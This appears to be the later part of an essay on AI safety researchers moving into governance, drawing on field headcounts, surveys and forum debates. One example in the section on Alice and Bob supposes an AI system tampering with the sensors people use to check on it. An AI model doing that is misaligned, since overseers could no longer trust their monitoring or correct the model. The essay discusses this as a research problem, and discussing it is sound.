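| Briefing officials | Explaining how easily users can remove a model's safeguards | No |

Someone who runs evaluations at a company and then at AISI is still doing the same kind of work. The main change is who reads the results and what those readers can do in response.

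Oversight of computing power is a bigger change of subject, and a researcher who has spent years studying how models reason has no special advantage in it over a hardware engineer. It appeals to people who want enforceable agreements, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them are hard to hide.

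Technical work can also reduce a rule's unwanted side effects. If a government restricted the release of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, outside researchers would find it harder to study how models work. Engineers could help by building software that lets those researchers run experiments on a model without getting a copy of it.

People who draft rules often have to work out technical content that politicians have left blank. The American executive order of October 2023 directed agencies to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous abilities, but someone still had to decide what those should contain. Briefings can involve surprisingly basic facts. By one second-hand account, an influential policymaker became more favourable to restricting the open release of some models after learning that people can modify a trained model with a small fraction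 of the computing power needed to create it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that access to policymakers may matter more in a briefing than research skill.

### How many people have switched?

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 500 full-time staff did non-technical AI safety work in 2025, up from 100 in 2022. This work includes policy, governance and advocacy. He estimated that technical staff grew from 300 to about 600 over the same period, so the non-technical share of the field rose from a quarter to nearly half.

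Some of that increase probably comes from better counting. In McAleese's list, about 295 of the non-technical posts are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he estimated the whole non-technical field at 100. Some of those organisations have grown, but he also included more organisations in the new count. He estimated each one's size from its website, LinkedIn and published work, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses.

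The growth in governance jobs also doesn't show how many technical researchers switched, because lawyers, civil servants and new graduates could have filled all 400 extra posts. By McAleese's estimates, 85 of the non-technical posts are at three government bodies founded since 2023: the European AI Office, AISI and CAISI.

A headcount of this kind can easily miss even well-known moves. MIRI appears twice, as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded that year with five staff, although four people from its governance team wrote the draft agreement. Krueger appears only as the head of a technical group at Cambridge. Irving's move would not count as a switch, because the list classes 50 of AISI's staff as technical and his safety research is technical work.

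Alumni surveys track people rather than posts, but they don't establish how many have moved into governance either. In 2024, 72 people who had attended the first four MATS programmes, a little under half of the total, responded to a MATS survey. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either at an organisation or independently. Many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work. One wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government, and another was thinking of moving into governance because the field seemed to lack technical knowledge. The survey gave no figure for those who had already moved into governance.

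A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 replies, mostly from more recent alumni. MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. It sorts employers into AI safety organisations, leading AI companies, government and academia, so a researcher who left an interpretability nonprofit for a policy nonprofit would stay in the same category.

The evidence on people who take more than one fellowship is slightly better. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine programmes, 139 had done at least one other. The most common pairings were two technical programmes or two governance programmes. Only four people had taken part in both MATS and Talos, a European policy fellowship. These figures would miss anyone who moved directly into a job, as all the senior researchers did, but they show no sign of many junior people moving between technical work and governance.

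None of these sources counts how many researchers moved into governance, so the size of the trend is unknown. If McAleese's totals are even roughly right, technical research gained far more people than it lost.

### Are there jobs for those who want to move?

Irving thinks this is an especially good time for technical people to work in government, and he has publicly invited experienced research directors to apply for his old job. Junior people face a harder market. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, only a minority of them in governance. The governance employers mostly wanted people who knew policy and had direct experience of government. They said that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how regulation works, and that people learn much of this only on the job.

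Organisations across the field also lacked senior staff to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who could already work independently. That favours established researchers with good reputations over recent machine learning graduates. Even training in policy may not be enough to get hired. One Canadian software developer took a master's degree in international affairs, wrote a thesis on how states could prepare for an AI crisis and completed a government internship. He then applied to AI policy organisations and for every government technology policy job he could find, but got no interviews.

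More fellowships now offer a route into governance work. MATS has added tracks in technical governance and in policy and strategy, but in summer 2026 it received about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places across all its tracks.

Government posts can also be unstable. The Trump administration reorganised and renamed the American institute that had hired Christiano. In April 2026, it dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It appointed Chris Fall instead, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that he was resigning after three months. A researcher who gives up a secure post to advise such an agency risks its leaders and priorities changing before the work has any effect.

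Money is available, though not reliably. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) had reserves for about two years but did not know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for policy and communications. Its next fundraiser missed its $6 million target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), more than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. An anonymous donor then offered $2.9 million to reach the target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, the two gifts would cover nearly two years of spending at MIRI's projected 2025 rate.

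## Does the technical field lose depth when its researchers leave?

The technical field could have lost depth even as it grew if the people who left for governance understood the hardest problems best, or if the remaining community began to reason worse.

### Alice leaves and Bob stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, not because solving them might save humanity. To explain how this happens, he imagines two new researchers who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university and joined a fellowship or won a small grant.

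Alice chooses to work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has a small result to show. Wentworth thinks it won't help with any problem likely to matter, but Bob feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see whether a researcher is producing something but very hard to measure whether the research improves humanity's chances. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with researchers like Bob.

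Alice had no way to make progress on her problem, so the field doesn't lose a solution when she leaves, but it does lose someone who could have told Bob, or Bob's funders, what his result leaves out. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, rather than persuade Alice to stay. He thinks these recruits can see ways to make progress on the core problems, and he wants them to form a community mostly separate from the current one.

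He also thinks many newcomers never get as far as Alice. In another of his examples, Carol notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no starting point within a few seconds, and turns back to something easier. Carol stays in technical research, so the field can lose depth this way even when no researchers leave.

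The 2022 advice would have sorted Alice and Bob the same way. Larsen and colleagues thought that six to twelve months of trying would often show whether someone had a reasonable chance of becoming one of the best, but they also admitted that alignment research provides poor feedback. If so, a test based on apparent progress will favour whoever picked the easier problem.

Wentworth invented Alice and Bob and offers no data. He takes the field's preference for easy problems as given, and notes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. In a long reply to his post, one reader denied that Alice had judged correctly. On this view, she gave up at the first obstacle, because the theoretical objections to both research topics were far from proving that either must fail. Finding the shortest route through many cities is very hard in general, for instance, but some restricted versions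 of the problem may have fast solutions. If Akbir Khan and colleagues had treated debate as hopeless, they would not have found that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers.

The reply is a good reason to doubt that Bob's work is worthless. It is a weaker objection to Wentworth's account of who stays, because a researcher with visible results will get funding more easily whether or not the results matter.

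### Has theoretical work shrunk?

If Wentworth is right, theoretical work should have declined while the field grew. The clearest sign of this is in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how intelligent agents form beliefs and pursue goals. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese lists ten people at MIRI under this heading and marks the group as closed in 2024. The three remaining groups have eight people, so by this count agent foundations shrank from 18 people to 8 while technical research as a whole roughly doubled. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 100 posts in evaluations and 65 in interpretability, but only one in agent foundations.

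These figures are rough because McAleese assumes that each organisation has always been its current size, so his data can show groups opening and closing but not growing or shrinking. He also gives each organisation a single category, so any theorists at a company he lists under interpretability are not counted as theorists. The whole decline comes from one institute, MIRI, which had judged its main research programme a failure years before it turned to policy, so its researchers don't seem to have abandoned work that was going well.

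Participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *psa almost nobody is working on alignment*, argued over how much serious alignment work was still being done. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people were working directly on alignment, and thought researchers had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods that would keep working however capable AI became. The commenter considered the incremental work valuable but saw a real chance that it would fail if AI began improving very fast, and thought policymakers and machine learning researchers tended to underrate the alternatives.

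Another participant thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because people couldn't see how to apply it to language models. Five years earlier, many had assumed that building AGI would require deep insights into intelligence, which might also show how to steer it. Developers instead made great progress by adding computing power and data, and alignment researchers took up trial and error too. Somebody replied that the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, intends its theory for language models. Someone else asked how trial and error could work on a general intelligence that was already out of control. The main reason to want theory is that such an error might leave nobody able to try again.

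Richard Ngo puts more of the blame on AI companies. In *What just happened?* (2026), he recalls that around 2018 Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. All three then worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they justified as a step towards such methods. That work helped turn language models into popular products, but according to Ngo the more ambitious methods mostly never arrived. Ngo saw some of this himself while working at DeepMind and OpenAI, but he also relies on his own interpretation of other people's motives. If he is right, much of the loss of depth happened inside companies, among people who still called their work alignment, and began years before anyone urged researchers to move into governance.

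### Experimental skill

A commenter on the 2022 post worried about losing good experimenters. Larsen and colleagues had listed skills that suited people to buying time, including designing experiments, building on other people's ideas and doing ordinary machine learning research. The commenter said this more or less described a good empirical researcher, and that the field would need such people to put the theorists' ideas into practice even if current experiments were useless, which the commenter strongly doubted.

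The post gave two partial answers. It exempted people with promising agendas, and its authors thought the field valued technical work so highly that it was unlikely to move too far away from it. But the exemption doesn't cover a first-rate experimenter whose talent is making other people's ideas work. The commenter also estimated that nearly half the field was already buying time under the post's broad definition, which seemed to include most safety staff at AI companies. If so, the field had almost reached the post's 50% target before anyone moved.

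How much skill the field loses depends on where people go. The 100 new evaluation posts suggest that interest in testing has created work for experimenters, but someone who spends two years briefing officials gets little technical practice. Even the evaluators may be doing less to make models safer than they would have elsewhere. The commenter who counted a few hundred alignment researchers saw work on detecting misalignment grow a lot relative to work on building aligned systems. Researchers made this shift partly because they expected alignment to become easier once they had good examples of misalignment.

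Jan Kulveit worried more about how the newcomers would affect governance. He suspected that anyone the 2022 post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for ambitious work on buying time. He thought the field badly needed people who understood both the technical and strategic problems, but that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm.

Another commenter doubted that newcomers had to master the existing governance literature, and considered much of it political advocacy presented as inquiry. Mau, who had argued for taking governments seriously, suggested about ten hours of reading and ten hours of conversation, which the commenter agreed was worthwhile. That is far less preparation than the direct experience of government that employers were asking for by late 2025.

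Kulveit and Wentworth are worried about different people. Alice understands the technical problem, so she would be useful in governance, but the technical field would lose her judgement. When a researcher leaves without having understood the problem, the technical field loses little, but that researcher is closer to the newcomer Kulveit feared.

### A community organised around persuasion

Oliver Habryka thought buying time might be one of the best uses of his own time, but the idea of a community of 10,000 people attempting it terrified him. He expected a group organised around political action to reason much worse than one organised around shared questions. Its members would be tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power, which would drive away honest people and confuse everyone, including the members, about what alignment means. He especially didn't want young people to spend their first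 few years persuading others, because that makes it hard to examine the ideas honestly. He thought the damage had already begun, because researchers trying to reach a machine learning audience had forced their arguments into the format of ordinary papers, and some readers came away thinking that alignment meant teaching moral philosophy to AI.

Another commenter asked why the field couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win political power, since the world was at stake, and regain that integrity afterwards. Habryka answered that people would need good judgement most when AI made the world chaotic. They would also still have to solve alignment, and he had seen clever people working on that problem talk themselves into building more capable AI. He added that a group directing billions of dollars attracts manipulators, and that its members would find it harder to resist them once they had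 stopped trusting each other's reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues argued that outreach could improve the field's thinking because outsiders would find mistakes in its arguments. That seems right when the outsiders are machine learning researchers who know enough to object, but it is less convincing for a campaign, where organisers usually want supporters to repeat a message.

In 2023 Ngo, then at OpenAI, described two futures for AI safety. In one, people in the field know more about advanced AI systems than anyone else. The best young machine learning researchers come to them to talk about the models and pick up the main ideas of alignment. People build demonstrations together and develop a feel for how the systems work, which improves their research. When the public demands regulation, many competent people are ready to work in the institutions that carry it out.

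In Ngo's other future, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement, reaching more people but alienating many of the most competent ones. Activists overstate the dangers of existing models to win support, and members feel that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking the problem seriously. Just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power, some safety advocates obstruct useful alignment research because it might speed up AI or help someone misuse it. The resulting laws have many gaps because the movement cares more about making a statement than getting the details right. Ngo had already seen small signs of this, such as a friend of his who was told they were "worse than Hitler" for being a machine learning researcher.

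One commenter replied that the contrast works just as well in reverse. The experts might make steady progress on interpretability but too slowly to prevent a disaster, or they might draw talented people into making AI more capable. The activists might build a broad coalition and win national laws and international cooperation, much as environmentalists helped move hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology. Ngo conceded that climate activists had done well at funding renewable energy. But he thought alignment research was harder to speed up this way, because progress is harder to measure, money is less of a constraint and the problem changes faster. He added that he was describing people's psychology as well as their results. He said he wasn't asking anyone to stop campaigning for a pause, only to consider how it affected the community's culture.

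Neither story is evidence about which future is more likely, and Ngo acknowledged exaggerating both. His views have since moved somewhat towards the activists'. In *What just happened?* he gives up on "alignment research" as a cause to rally people around and is more enthusiastic about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community. He credits the movement's members with courage but doubts they think clearly enough about politics. He remains keen on agent foundations, now as a way to align AI systems built from neural networks.

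He now thinks fear of criticising powerful people did much to corrupt the technical community's reasoning. One example is that he found he had once voted strongly against a post that touched on the subject, probably because he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. Habryka's worries about advocacy could still be correct, but this weakens the case for staying in technical research to protect the field's culture, at least for people whose work depends on an AI company.

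### Companies without safety-minded staff

A commenter warned Akash Wasil that AI companies would lose their safety-minded staff through "evaporative cooling". In this process, the people who care most about safety leave first, their former colleagues care less on average, and those who still care find it harder to stay. Wasil agreed that this was a risk, especially if a large share of people left, but his advice was only about whether a few more people should leave. He saw a stronger case for staying at OpenAI than at DeepMind or Anthropic, because several safety staff had just left OpenAI.

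AI labs may have few technical safety researchers to spare. McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 15 technical safety staff, DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. One commenter was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so low, and another put DeepMind's team at more than 40. But if McAleese's estimates are close, five departures would remove a third of OpenAI's team or an eighth of Anthropic's.

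Public advice is also difficult to aim at only a few people. Ngo suggests that individuals should act as if they were choosing for a much wider group, partly because others will copy them or reason the same way. He uses this principle to argue against joining or staying at an unethical organisation in order to limit the harm it does. Wasil's readers can apply the same principle by asking what would happen if everyone who found his argument convincing resigned. That prospect should alarm someone who believes that safety teams restrain their employers, but it should be much less worrying to someone who believes, as Ngo largely does, that the teams' work has mostly helped the companies build more capable AI.

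### Can researchers come back?

Leaving would matter less if people could easily return. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer planning a career in governance suggested that it may be easier to switch from technical research to policy than the reverse. Someone with policy experience replied that a respectable technical job might help with some policy applications, but three months of studying AI safety alone would not, and might leave a strange gap on a CV.

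Irving and Christiano have both gone back to technical organisations after working for governments. This is encouraging, but both stayed close to technical work while in government, and their reputations would have got them hired at most organisations. Krueger and Larsen, who moved into advocacy, have not returned to full-time technical research, though they may not want to.

A junior researcher like Alice is in a weaker position. After a few months on a hard problem she has no results, and technical organisations prefer people who have shown they can work independently. If she regrets leaving and wants to return, she will have to compete with Bob, who has published.
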